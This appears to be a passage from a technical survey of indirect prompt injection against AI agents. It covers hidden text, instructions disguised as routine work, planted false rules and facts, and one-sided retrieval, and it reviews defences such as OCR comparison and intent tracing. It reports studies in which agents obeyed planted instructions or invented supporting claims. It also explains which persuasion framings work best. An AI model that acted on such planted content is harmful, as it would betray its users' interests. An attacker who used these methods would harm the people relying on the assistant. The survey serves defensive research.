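A developer can remove many concealed instructions before the model reads the document, starting with whatever a browser wouldn't display. Comments, headers and most metadata are easy to remove. Text hidden by styling is harder, because white text is invisible only on a white background and ordinary text may be behind an image. Removing it reliably requires software that works out the page's layout as a browser would.

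Once software has converted a page to plain text, nothing in the text shows which sentences were hidden. A developer who extracts the text before cleaning it loses that information and gives the model the page in the form in which hidden instructions worked best.

The next step is to normalise the characters, which means deleting those that print nothing and converting unusual variants to their standard forms. Microsoft (2026) recommends doing this both before a filter searches an email for suspicious words and before an AI system reads it. The advice is based on a phishing campaign that began using non-printing characters on 9 February 2026. Microsoft's search for such characters matched about 21,000 messages the day before and more than 1.3 million that day. The company had built the search to find hidden instructions to AI systems, but the messages it sampled contained none. The attackers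 had used the characters to break up words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognise those words.

Normalising can damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses a non-printing character to separate parts of a word, and many emoji are sequences joined by other non-printing characters. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain the characters that Microsoft was looking for, so its first search flagged harmless messages. A developer should therefore delete the characters that have no use in ordinary text and make exceptions for known sequences. Normalising also does not remove encoded text, because it consists of ordinary visible characters.

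A more general method is to compare the extracted text with the page as displayed. Software makes an image of the page, reads it with optical character recognition (OCR), and checks which parts of the extracted text are missing from the image. This works for any hiding method that affects what appears on the page, including one the developer has never seen.

*PhantomLint* (2025) uses this comparison to find hidden prompts in documents. For each block of text, it first looks for passages that resemble a prompt to a language model. If it finds any, it draws the part of the page that should contain the block and reads it with OCR. Let *T* be the extracted text, *O* the text that OCR can read, and *S* the suspicious passages. The software reports a hidden prompt if

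$$S\cap(T\setminus O)\neq\varnothing$$

which means that at least some text is both suspicious and missing from the visible page. Suppose a paper about prompt injection quotes an attack in its main text and also contains a real order to reviewers in white. Both passages are suspicious, but OCR can read the quotation, so the software reports only the white text. A hidden page number would be missing from the image too, but it doesn't resemble a prompt.

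Requiring both conditions greatly reduces false alarms, including those from OCR errors, since a misread word in an ordinary paragraph isn't suspicious. But the software then has the same weakness as text classifiers, because it has to recognise a prompt by its wording. It would probably not flag the hidden newsletter text in Sublime's example.

A developer can avoid that problem by giving the model only the text that OCR reads. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* describes a test of PDF text extractors. Most of the open-source ones passed on invisible text, while some commercial cloud services didn't, probably because they turn each page into an image and read that. Microsoft's email filter can also read a picture of the message. However, OCR takes more computing time and sometimes misreads figures, which matters a lot for invoices. It also passes on any encoded string that the page displays.

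Finally, people who review an assistant's work should see what the model received. Suppose an assistant reads one of the October emails and asks a financial controller for permission to forward an invoice to accounts. The controller opens the email, sees an ordinary invoice and approves. Human approval fails here because the controller saw a different version of the email from the one the assistant read.

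If the approval screen instead highlighted any extracted text missing from the displayed email, with non-printing characters converted to letters, the controller would see the hidden instruction immediately. Showing only the differences keeps the task manageable, since few people would read the full extracted text of every document. An encoded string would remain unreadable, but a reviewer could still ask why an invoice contained one.

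### Concealment as evidence

Hiding an instruction helps an attacker avoid notice by human readers, but it also makes the instruction easier for software to find, because a scanner can measure the difference between the text a document contains and the text it displays. Khodayari and colleagues therefore suggest using invisibility as a signal. Microsoft makes the same argument about non-printing characters, which are so rare in normal email that their presence is a strong warning.

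Some kinds of hidden text are a stronger warning sign than others. Ordinary web pages are full of hidden text, such as closed menus and answers that appear only when a visitor clicks a question, so a scanner that flagged all of it would be useless. Non-printing characters are much rarer, but most of Microsoft's remaining matches for them before the phishing campaign began were harmless. These came from security systems, mailbox providers and researchers who were testing or forwarding such messages.

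Hidden text is much stronger evidence of an attack when it also reads as an order, so combining these two weak signs can be useful even when attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose a scanner checks a million pages, 100 of which contain planted orders, and 87 of those orders are hidden. Suppose also that 300,000 harmless pages contain some hidden text and 1,000 harmless pages contain wording that resembles an order. Either sign alone would produce far more false alarms than real ones. But most of those 1,000 pages are articles that discuss attacks in visible text. If only 10 of them hide the wording, a scanner that requires both signs flags 87 attacks and 10 harmless pages.

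Accessibility is the best reason not to treat all hidden text as hostile. Screen readers rely on image descriptions and button labels that sighted users never see. A system that deletes them may lose the only explanation of a chart, and could make an assistant less useful to the blind people who depend on it most. Many scanned PDFs also contain an invisible layer of text for searching over the image of each page, so a rule against invisible text would delete all of the document's text. Comparing the invisible text with OCR of the page image handles this case well, because the words match.

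However, exempting all accessibility text from scanning would be a mistake. Khodayari and colleagues found an instruction to an AI system in an image description, and more attackers would use such descriptions if scanners ignored them. It is better to keep the descriptions but check them for instructions to AI systems. A label normally describes something, such as a search button or a chart of quarterly sales, so an instruction to forward an email does not belong in one.

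Another useful test is whether the text was meant for any person. In the October invoice emails, the attackers marked the hidden passage so that screen readers would skip it too. This isn't proof of an attack, because closed menus can also be unavailable to screen readers until someone opens them. But when no reader can reach a passage by any ordinary route and it contains an order to forward an invoice, there are good grounds for a scanner to block the email.

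Not all hidden instructions are hostile. Google found site owners who used them to have AI summaries include relevant context, and it classed these instructions as benign. An assistant still has no reason to obey them, since the user didn't ask for them and can't see them. Removing the hidden text deals with both hostile and benign instructions, so the developer doesn't have to judge the author's motives.

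These defences do not stop visible instructions that look routine, so attackers can get around them by not hiding their text. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a fake email thread misled an AI summariser this way.

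## Instructions disguised as ordinary content

A disguised instruction is a readable request that a person wouldn't recognise as an attack, because it looks like a company policy, the next step in a procedure or a message from a colleague. In one such technique, which Damianakis and Psounis include in PIAtlas, the attacker presents the malicious action as a step in the task's own procedure.

An attack can also disguise what the agent does. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot produced the summary the user wanted and asked whether it was helpful, so the user had no reason to suspect anything. Either answer triggered the planted instruction to store a malicious rule in Copilot's memory, where it could affect later conversations.

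### An ordinary-looking work email

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of deception to get people to do something harmful. Early attackers could add direct instructions to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed them. As models became better at ignoring such instructions, attackers adopted methods that work on people.

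OpenAI's example is an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a reorganisation and lists several routine tasks. One task concerns an employee's name and address, which the email later asks the assistant to submit to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new-employee process.

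OpenAI doesn't say how many tests there were, and the result for one email and one user request is not enough to establish how often such attacks work in general. The user's request also suited the attacker, since an assistant told to check every source has some reason to consult a system that an email mentions. The disguise is imperfect, because the email refers to the recipient's AI assistant and claims that it has authorisation. That might puzzle an attentive reader, though a busy one could easily miss it.

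OpenAI also reports that filters that classify incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this sort, and compares the problem to detecting a lie. It gives no miss rate, but the claim fits Biswas's finding that Protect AI's classifier scored harmless-sounding instructions much lower when ordinary text surrounded them. *AttriGuard* (2026) makes a similar point about requests worded as company policy, which contain none of the override phrases that many filters look for.

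### Persuading web agents

Two studies measured how well persuasion works on web agents, which operate a browser for a user. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as looking up a calendar event, on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They planted text in places that ordinary users can edit. The text came from 35 templates, each combining one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five techniques known to work on language models. Pairing each template with each task gave 630 cases for each of six models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link to an attacker's site.

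Agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%), with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in only 17% of runs, but it completed only 22% of its tasks when there was no attack.

Many of these texts are poorly disguised. They average 787 characters, and most people would notice a long policy announcement in the address field of a dinner invitation. A smaller experiment on two of the tasks came closer to real disguise by changing at most a fifth of the planted text so that it referred to what the user wanted. Clicks rose from 7 to 39 in 210 attempts on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. GPT-5's clicks rose only from one to two across both tasks.

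Korgul and colleagues call these their two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with initial success rates of 3% and 7%. They also warn against generalising from such a small sample, but the increases are large for a minor change in wording.

The form of the request also mattered. In a controlled comparison, three models clicked planted buttons 46% to 66% of the time but planted links only 6% to 9% of the time, perhaps because a button looks more like part of the website.

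Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, planted requests that look more like normal parts of a page, such as an extra form field or a pop-up. They combined five kinds of persuasion with four harmful aims: getting the agent to grant permissions, download files, disclose personal details or disclose sensitive data such as card numbers. They also varied how well each request fitted the user's goal and the known facts. This produced 500 tasks across five settings, including job applications and surveys. Five open-source agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o, did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of cases on average.

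The success rate was about 12% lower on copies of 26 real websites. Most of that drop came from agents that couldn't operate the more complicated pages, so it isn't evidence of better resistance. The much lower rate in TRAP may partly reflect its newer models and its less natural requests, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

### Official notices and routine steps

Both studies compared kinds of persuasion, though their categories match only roughly. Korgul and colleagues report how many successful attacks used each kind. Each kind appeared in 540 runs, so dividing its count by 540 gives its success rate.

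| How the request is presented | Korgul and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As consistent with the task or an earlier commitment | 31% | 76% |
| As coming from an authority or trusted party | 24% | 76% |
| As something most other people have done | 32% | 65% |
| As a reward or returned favour | 25% | 70% |
| As urgent or in short supply | 24% | 63% |

Wu and colleagues then tested how much the appearance of authority contributed. They removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from pages that imitated a trusted party and left the rest unchanged. The success rate fell by 14.3% on average, and by 30.8% for the framework Agent-E. It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative reductions, but the average success rate would be above 60% either way. In one task, Agent-E had cited government regulations in its log as the reason for obeying. After the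 researchers removed the word "government", it instead wrote that the agent should not disclose personal information.

Another experiment varied a planted request at the end of a course registration form. Agents complied 55% of the time even when the request came with no persuasion. The rate rose to 78% when the page presented the request as a step towards registering for the same course, and fell to 48% when it mentioned a different course. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 12 runs per framework for each version, so the drop from 55% to 48% could be chance.

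Newer models seem to react differently to authority. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested email assistants on deceptive messages that contained no override commands or fake system messages. All six models in the main test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, safely handled every phishing email from older public collections. The study then adapted new emails to each model over several rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still did well, but the other four often failed to choose a safe action such as reporting or ignoring the email. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 also frequently complied with the malicious request.

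Phishing emails that seemed to continue existing work were more likely to succeed, while those that relied on authority or urgency were less likely to. These correlations were weak, but a direct test supported them. GPT-5.4 responded safely to only 25% of emails written using a general set of instructions that favoured seeming to continue existing work. When the researchers changed the instructions to favour authority and urgency instead, it responded safely to every email. They seem to have tested each version with only about a dozen emails, so the exact rates mean little.

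This may be because newer models have learned to associate official warnings and deadlines with phishing. A request that appears to continue last week's conversation has no such obvious sign, and honest colleagues send similar requests every day, so it is probably the more dangerous disguise for current models.

### Whether explicit reasoning helps

A model that reasons before it answers might notice that a request has nothing to do with its task, but it might also find better arguments for obeying. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, compared a standard and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B on three invented applications for a data scientist job. The weakest candidate had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier, but their CV contained planted instructions in white text. These instructions were hidden rather than disguised as ordinary content, but the test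 is still relevant to how a reasoning model handles planted instructions.

Both versions chose the best-qualified candidate when there was no planted text, but selected the cashier when given a simple order to do so. The standard version invented technical experience that a recruiter could have checked against the CV. The reasoning version planned how to make the cashier look good, then argued that a native German speaker would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. That argument is harder to dismiss because it uses a true fact.

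A more complicated set of instructions told the model to present particular weaknesses as strengths. The standard version ignored the most absurd instruction, to praise a mediocre grade. The reasoning version followed it, but also wrote in its recommendation that it had "reframed" the candidate's basic skills, which could have alerted the recruiter.

Wirth presents this as a qualitative case study of possible failures and does not estimate how often they occur. The two versions probably also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain every difference. The study shows that reasoning can make a manipulated answer more convincing, but it does not show that reasoning makes manipulation more likely. In TRAP, the most vulnerable model (DeepSeek-R1) and the least vulnerable (GPT-5) are both reasoning models.

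What the model reasons about seems to matter more. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to identify text meant to redirect it and to check whether its next action follows from the user's task. The table gives their results on AgentDojo. The fixed attacks were types the model hadn't encountered in training.

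| Version of the model | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained on attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained on attacks, with reasoning about the task | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

Reasoning improved security and usefulness compared with training on attacks alone, though the trained model still completed fewer tasks than the original. A fuller method used more varied attacks and rewarded the model for completing the user's task safely. It reduced the average success rate of adaptive attacks to 3–4% on two small models. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases per model, but the evidence is stronger than Wirth's. Reasoning appears to help when the model uses it to check a planned action against the user's task.

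### Tracing an instruction to its source

Software can also check what a model intends to do. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, describe a system called IntentGuard that works in three steps:

1. The system inserts text into the model's reasoning to make it list the instructions it intends to follow, once at the start and again at the end.
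2. Software compares each listed instruction with the input to find where it came from.
3. If the instruction came from untrusted text, the system either asks the user to confirm it or removes the passage and runs the model again.

An ordinary instruction detector might flag a professor's homework rules in an email, while IntentGuard flags them only if the model intends to follow them.

The success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo fell from 72% to 9% with Qwen3-32B and from 73% to 10% with gpt-oss-20b. The system raised no false alarms on harmless tasks. The share of harmless tasks completed fell in only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark, from 84% to 81%. Finding the source of the instructions took less than a tenth of a second. The list requires some extra output. A developer must also be able to insert text into the model's reasoning, which companies that sell access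 to closed models usually don't allow.

The defence also depends on a complete list. Kang and colleagues compared the lists with the instructions Qwen3-32B followed under attack, counting both the user's instructions and the planted ones. The model followed 30.2% of all the instructions, but its lists omitted more than a third of those it followed (10.9% of the total).

IntentGuard checks where an instruction came from, but not whether it serves the user's task, and it treats every instruction from untrusted text as malicious. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require a model to follow retrieved instructions, such as completing the to-do items in an email. They propose that the user mark the email as trusted, but the user would then also be trusting any item an attacker wrote. Asking the user to confirm each item may not help much either, since a person wouldn't recognise a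 disguised instruction as an attack.

### Comparing each step with the task

Other defences check whether an action serves the user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) separates task alignment, which concerns the whole run, from action alignment, which concerns each step. A cooking assistant asked for recipes may search a recipe collection, but it has no reason to open medical records. If it recorded kitchen conversations to find out which ingredients were available, the run as a whole would still be about recipes, but the user never authorised the recording. Checking only the whole run is therefore not enough.

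Wu and colleagues built a defence called SUPERVISOR that checks actions before an agent carries them out. It compares the web page with facts the agent already has, such as the correct address for a job application. It also uses the user's request to limit the kinds of action the agent may take and the sensitivity of the data it may enter. SUPERVISOR reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% relative to no defence, but it increased running time by 7.7% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.7% to 79.0%.

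These are good results for a modest overhead, but the test favoured the defence. The researchers designed their attacks to conflict with known facts or the user's goal, the two things SUPERVISOR checks. In one success, it blocked a pop-up requesting an ID number because the background information stated that the job application required no sensitive data, a detail few real users would think to provide.

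Some defences instead look for the cause of an action. They run the agent again on the same documents without the user's task, and flag any action that occurs both times, since the documents alone must have caused it. *APEX* (2026) objects that such tests measure what caused an action, while the important question is what the user authorised. When someone asks an agent to follow a setup guide, the guide causes many actions that the user has authorised. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues also note that a planted instruction may take effect only for a particular user task, in which case a run without that task won't reveal it.

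### When the request falls within the task

The closer a planted request is to the user's goal, the harder it is for any of these checks to reject. When Wu and colleagues tested agents without a defence, attacks succeeded about 54% of the time if the request conflicted with the goal, and about 74% if it seemed consistent but went too far, such as a survey that asked for sensitive information. The rate reached 81% when the request fully matched the goal but something else on the page contradicted known facts. Among requests that fit the goal equally well, such contradictions changed the success rate by no more than three percentage points, so the agents seem to have made little use of those facts.

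SUPERVISOR had the same difficulty. When a user said only to complete a form, it assumed that entering personal data was acceptable and allowed a malicious field for private information. A more detailed request would have helped, but people use agents partly to avoid spelling out every step.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested how well agents choose which retrieved text to act on, in 89 tasks on a computer's command line. They removed necessary information from each user request and put it in a file or other output that the agent would probably read, next to an irrelevant instruction. The agent had to use the information and ignore the instruction. The researchers multiplied the rates at which it did each:

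$$T=U\times R$$

*U* is the share of tasks the agent completed after seeing the necessary information, counting only tasks it could do when given the full request. *R* is the share of irrelevant instructions it ignored. The score is *U* × *R*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 × 0.27, or 23%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.77 × 0.94, or 72%. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at the tasks but much worse at leaving out things the user hadn't requested.

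The irrelevant instructions were harmless, such as saving the system's version number to a file, so GPT-5.5's score doesn't show that it would obey a dangerous one. But relevance had a clear effect. Another model, MiniMax-M2.7, ignored 88% of generic instructions and only 50% of those written to suit the task.

Mavali and colleagues also tried six defences, and most of them suppressed useful information along with the irrelevant instructions. One defence, which removes suspected instructions from retrieved text, reduced the share of irrelevant instructions that GPT-5.4 mini followed from 65% to 3%, but task completion fell from 36% to 1%. Task Shield, which checks text against the user's task, reduced the share followed to 7% and kept task completion at 33%. Two other models didn't see the same benefit, probably because Task Shield relies on the protected model to judge what is relevant.

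Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, but an attacker has added a line to the invoice requesting payment to a new account. The user authorised a payment, so this one will pass a check on the type of action. A stricter check could compare the account number with the user's request, but the request doesn't include one because the user expected the invoice to supply it. The agent would need other evidence of the correct account, such as the supplier's earlier invoices or confirmation through a known phone number.

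## Content that shifts reasoning without giving an order

An attacker can redirect a supplier's payment by changing the account number printed on the invoice. The agent then pays the wrong account while doing what its user asked, and the invoice contains no instruction that a defence could trace to its source or train the model to ignore.

An assistant that screens loan applications could approve a bad one because a document misstates the lender's income rule or the applicant's income, or because it lists ten payments made on time and leaves out two defaults. Researchers have tested false criteria, false facts and one-sided selections, but mostly on different tasks and with different definitions of success, so the reported success rates don't show which is the most dangerous.

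### False criteria

Liu and colleagues, who gave the example of a false rule about links in spam, tested such rules on three tasks: deciding whether an email is spam, whether a comment is toxic and whether a film review is negative. They ran five open models, with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 1,000 emails, 1,000 comments and 2,000 reviews, split evenly between the two possible answers.

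They counted only correct answers that the planted text turned into wrong ones. If *V*(*x*) is the model's label for a text *x*, *y* is the correct label and *s* is the planted addition, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\left|\{i: V(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } V(x_i+s_i)\neq y_i\}\right|}{\left|\{i: V(x_i)=y_i\}\right|}$$

This rate counts both spam that got through and honest emails that the model came to label as spam. A spammer cares only about the first kind of error.

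With no defence, planted rules flipped 94% of correct answers about comments and reviews on Gemma 3 27B, and 96% of those about emails. On the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the rates were 90% for comments, 78% for reviews and 93% for emails. Defences that add warnings to the prompt or repeat the task after the text had little effect on Gemma, where every rate stayed above 93%. One of these defences cut the success rate of an order-based attack on the review task from 100% to 1.6%.

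The attacker didn't need to know the victim's data either. Rules based on invented emails flipped 98% of Gemma's correct answers about real emails. The attack rarely misled gpt-oss-20b about toxic comments or Qwen3-30B about reviews, but no model resisted it on all three tasks.

Across the 15 combinations of model and task, the planted rules tended to work better where the model had been more accurate without them (a correlation of 0.62). Liu and colleagues suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on rough shortcuts, and that a planted rule replaces one shortcut with another. This explanation is plausible, but 15 combinations from five models are weak evidence for it.

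The more important test was against StruQ and SecAlign, defenses that train a model to ignore instructions in its data. The table compares the planted rules with the Topic attack, which gradually leads up to an order.

| Task | Rule against StruQ | Order against StruQ | Rule against SecAlign | Order against SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 12.3% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Negative reviews | 56.1% | 7.2% | 22.8% | 3.4% |
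| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |

Against StruQ, the rules did much better than this order or any other the researchers tried. Against SecAlign, the order did much better on spam and marginally better on toxic comments, and its average over the three tasks was slightly higher (35% against 31%). Liu and colleagues conclude that training against orders leaves models vulnerable to planted rules. The StruQ results support that well, but with SecAlign it is hard to say that the attack succeeded because it contained no order.

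The researchers also checked whether the models still did their assigned job. They added one of four harmless instructions to the developer's prompt, such as answering in a particular format, and ran the spam task on Gemma. Under attack from planted rules, the model followed three of these instructions 98% of the time. It followed the fourth 76% of the time, compared with 69% without an attack. Under the order-based attacks, it followed none of them more than 49% of the time.

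This shows that the model kept reading and following the developer's prompt, so a monitor that looks for an abandoned task would detect nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues treat it as proof that the model's intent stayed intact, but it doesn't show how the model chose its label. A model could copy the wrong label from the planted argument and still put it in the requested format.

### Whether a false rule is an order

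The models may have copied the wrong label, because the full attack included a worked argument that ended in it. With the argument removed and no defence in place, the rules still flipped 35% to 62% of correct answers on Gemma and Qwen3-4B, depending on the task.

Like an order, a rule planted in a document can give the document's author authority that belongs to the developer, even when it is phrased as a statement. A spam filter that adopts a new definition of spam from an email lets the email's author decide what counts as spam. The filter can do this without getting any fact about the email wrong, so a planted rule is not quite the same as information.

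The SecAlign results fit this reading. The rates of 15% and 23% are far below the undefended rates, which we wouldn't expect if training against orders had no effect on planted rules. But the position of the planted rules could also explain the results. They came after the genuine text, and Li and colleagues found that a model trained with StruQ had learned to refuse whatever came last in the prompt. SecAlign may have taught a similar habit.

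Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, argue that whether a text works as an instruction depends on who reads it. They study language models that help investigators examine seized computers, where the suspect wrote much of the material. A human investigator would treat a note that a file "has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, but a model may take it as an order to skip the file. Nobody can fully predict how a model will read such a note, so a defender can't tell from the text alone whether to treat it as an injection or as false evidence.

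### False facts

Much of the research on false facts goes back to *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024). They chose a wrong answer to each question, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and added five false texts per question to the collection the system searched. In one collection of about 2.7 million genuine texts, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. The attacker could neither read the collection nor query the model. The eight models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the exact rates are now of historical interest.

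Five planted texts are a lot when a system retrieves only a handful. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Following the majority makes sense when sources are independent, but here one person wrote all five.

One false article can mislead even newer agents that can run further searches and compare what they find. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on a simulated internet in which one false article appeared at the top of the search results and the truthful articles were still available. In an example the paper describes as representative, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and gave its figure of $8.7 million with 90% confidence. One more search would have found three truthful articles that agreed with one another.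 GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure.

These two failures need different remedies. GPT-4o stopped searching too early, and requiring it to consult several sources might have prevented the error. GPT-5 had the correct figure in its context but chose the other one. These examples don't establish a failure rate, but they show that access to correct information doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

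*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested deep-research agents, which break a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report. None of the reports adopted the researchers' prepared false conclusions without planted content, but an average of 54.7% did when the researchers planted a single misleading document. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

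The result is worrying partly because the models had consistently classified the same material as misleading when the researchers asked them to check it. An agent in the middle of a long task evidently doesn't always apply the same scrutiny. However, the researchers designed the documents to look credible, attributed them to institutions of different standing, and kept only those that passed their checks. The 54.7% figure therefore applies to carefully made falsehoods, and a random error on a web page would probably have less effect.

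One document was enough here, while PoisonedRAG needed a majority, because the questions differ. Many pages state who runs OpenAI and so directly contradict a false answer, but few legitimate documents are likely to mention an invented research conclusion, let alone refute it.

### Assurances that failed

False statements don't always shift a model's reasoning. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether comments in program code could stop a model from reporting a security flaw. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect how the program runs. Thornton wrote 100 short code samples in three programming languages and put one known flaw in each sample. Eight models reviewed the samples with and without a comment claiming that a security team had already approved the code.

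| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The test compares the number of flaws a model found only without the comment to the number it found only with the comment, which were 12 and 11 for Llama 3.3. Individual answers changed about equally in both directions, as one would expect from ordinary variation between runs.

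More elaborate comments did no better. Thornton used 30 of the samples to test invented sign-offs by named reviewers and false arguments that cited real security standards. These comments seemed at first to help the models find flaws, but only because the 30 samples were easier than the rest.

This is good evidence against a large effect. It can't rule out a small one, because by Thornton's calculation even five extra misses in 100, with no gains to offset them, would fall just short of statistical significance. The main comment also went beyond stating a false fact, because it ended by telling the reader not to flag the flaw. Another version only misdescribed the code, for instance by calling a database query parameterised when it wasn't. With that version, the detection rate of each of the five commercial models was one to four percentage points lower than with no comments. The drops are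 small enough to be chance, though all five going the same way is a little suspicious.

Thornton suggests that these models resist because they can read the code itself. Even if a comment describes an unsafe query as safe, the query is still there on the next line. This can't be the full explanation, because Thornton also cites CodeCrash, a study in which misleading comments and names in code lowered models' performance by 23% on average. The tasks in that study required working out what code does, whereas many security flaws match patterns that appear thousands of times in a model's training data.

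An experiment by Breitinger and colleagues also suggests that being able to check a claim affects whether a model accepts it. They put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a simulated seized disk, along with a note stating that an image classifier had identified the animals as triceratops. When they asked an agent running on Gemma 4 12B whether the disk contained any pictures of rhinos, it said no and cited the note. Its tools returned every file as text, so it couldn't look at the photographs. After the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, the model pointed out that the note contradicted the photographs.

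That fix worked for only one of the two models tested, and the note also contained an order to change the label. Still, the comparison is useful because the false claim stayed the same and only the model's access to the evidence changed. An agent that reads a false account number on an invoice is like the agent that couldn't see the photographs, unless it can check the supplier's earlier invoices.

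Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance, but a real attacker could revise them until one worked. *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments adapted to the detector could mislead models that look for security flaws.

### One-sided selections of true facts

An attacker can bias a model's answer to a question such as whether a government should impose stricter limits on carbon emissions without stating anything false. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) tested what happens when someone adds passages that aim to be accurate but all favour the same side. The study used 452 open questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages on the same subjects. For each question, the researchers planted one, five or ten passages, and the system retrieved five passages per answer. The answers came from GPT-4.1, Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

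To measure an answer's stance, they used embedding vectors like those that a retrieval system compares. They took passages with different views on one question and found the direction *u* along which the vectors varied most. Since the passages shared a subject and differed mainly in their stance, that direction should run from one side of the debate to the other. If *E*(*d*) is the vector for a text *d*, its polarisation score is

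$$\text{PS}(d)=u^{\top}E(d)$$

The effect of the planted passages is the change in the answer's score:

$$B=\text{PS}(a_{\text{planted}})-\text{PS}(a_{\text{clean}})$$

If an answer scores 0.05 without the planted passages and 0.20 with them, *B* is 0.15. The score agreed closely with GPT-5.2's ratings of 350 passages on a scale from opposition to support (an average rank correlation of 0.91). The score has no natural unit, so a shift of 0.15 shows that the answer moved and in which direction, but not whether a reader would notice.

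The planted passages moved the answers of all three models towards the intended side, even though the prompt told the models to assess the passages critically. More passages moved the answers further. GPT-4.1's answers shifted about as much as those of Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model. This makes sense if the problem lies in what the models received, since even a careful reader given five one-sided passages has little evidence to weigh against them.

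With no defence, the planted passages also displaced relevant honest pages, and the system retrieved 15% to 98% fewer of them, depending on how many passages the researchers had planted. The collection held only about ten honest pages per question, so ten planted passages matched them in number. An attacker would probably need more passages, or better ones, on a subject that thousands of pages cover well.

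Fact-checking didn't distinguish the planted passages from the honest ones. Wu and Saxena ran both through WikiCheck, a program that compares each sentence with Wikipedia. It couldn't reach a verdict on about 70% of the sentences in each group. Among the rest, it found support for 73% of the planted sentences that favoured one side and 79% of those that favoured the other, but for 63% of the sentences in the honest passages.

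The checker contradicted more than a third of the checkable sentences in honest passages, so it makes many mistakes, some of them because it reads each sentence without its context. Its verdicts show that this kind of fact-checking can't catch the attack, but they don't establish that every planted sentence was true. A language model wrote all the planted sentences, so some may be false.

The attack also needs a question with room for disagreement, because it is hard to write an accurate passage that argues against a settled fact. On the Wikipedia questions, at least 86% of the planted passages were both relevant enough to outrank the honest ones and clearly slanted. On two other datasets with narrower questions, that share fell to 72–76% on one and 44–50% on the other, and the answers shifted less.

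Selection can also reinforce stereotypes. In an example from *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a system with planted documents was asked a neutral question about who performs well in maths and answered with a gender stereotype. The attacker in the study could also alter how the system compares texts, so the findings apply less to someone who can only publish a web page.

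Search results can be one-sided even when nobody has planted anything. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested agents on real business tasks, including research on start-ups that build AI agents. The models searched for the general topic and received mostly announcements of successful funding rounds. None of them then searched for failures or bankruptcies, and all missed negative events in the industry. An attacker who wants a favourable report on such a subject may have little to do, because the agent doesn't look for negative evidence.

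### The presentation of true facts

A true statement can mislead because of where it appears. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a suspect who plants a genuine, accurate receipt to support a false alibi.

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in search agents. They changed each benchmark question slightly so that it had a different answer, then planted accurate documents that supported the new answer. In the earlier example of ACME's income for the first quarter of 2020, such a document might correctly report the income for the first quarter of 2021. An agent that doesn't check the year will give the 2021 figure as the income for 2020.

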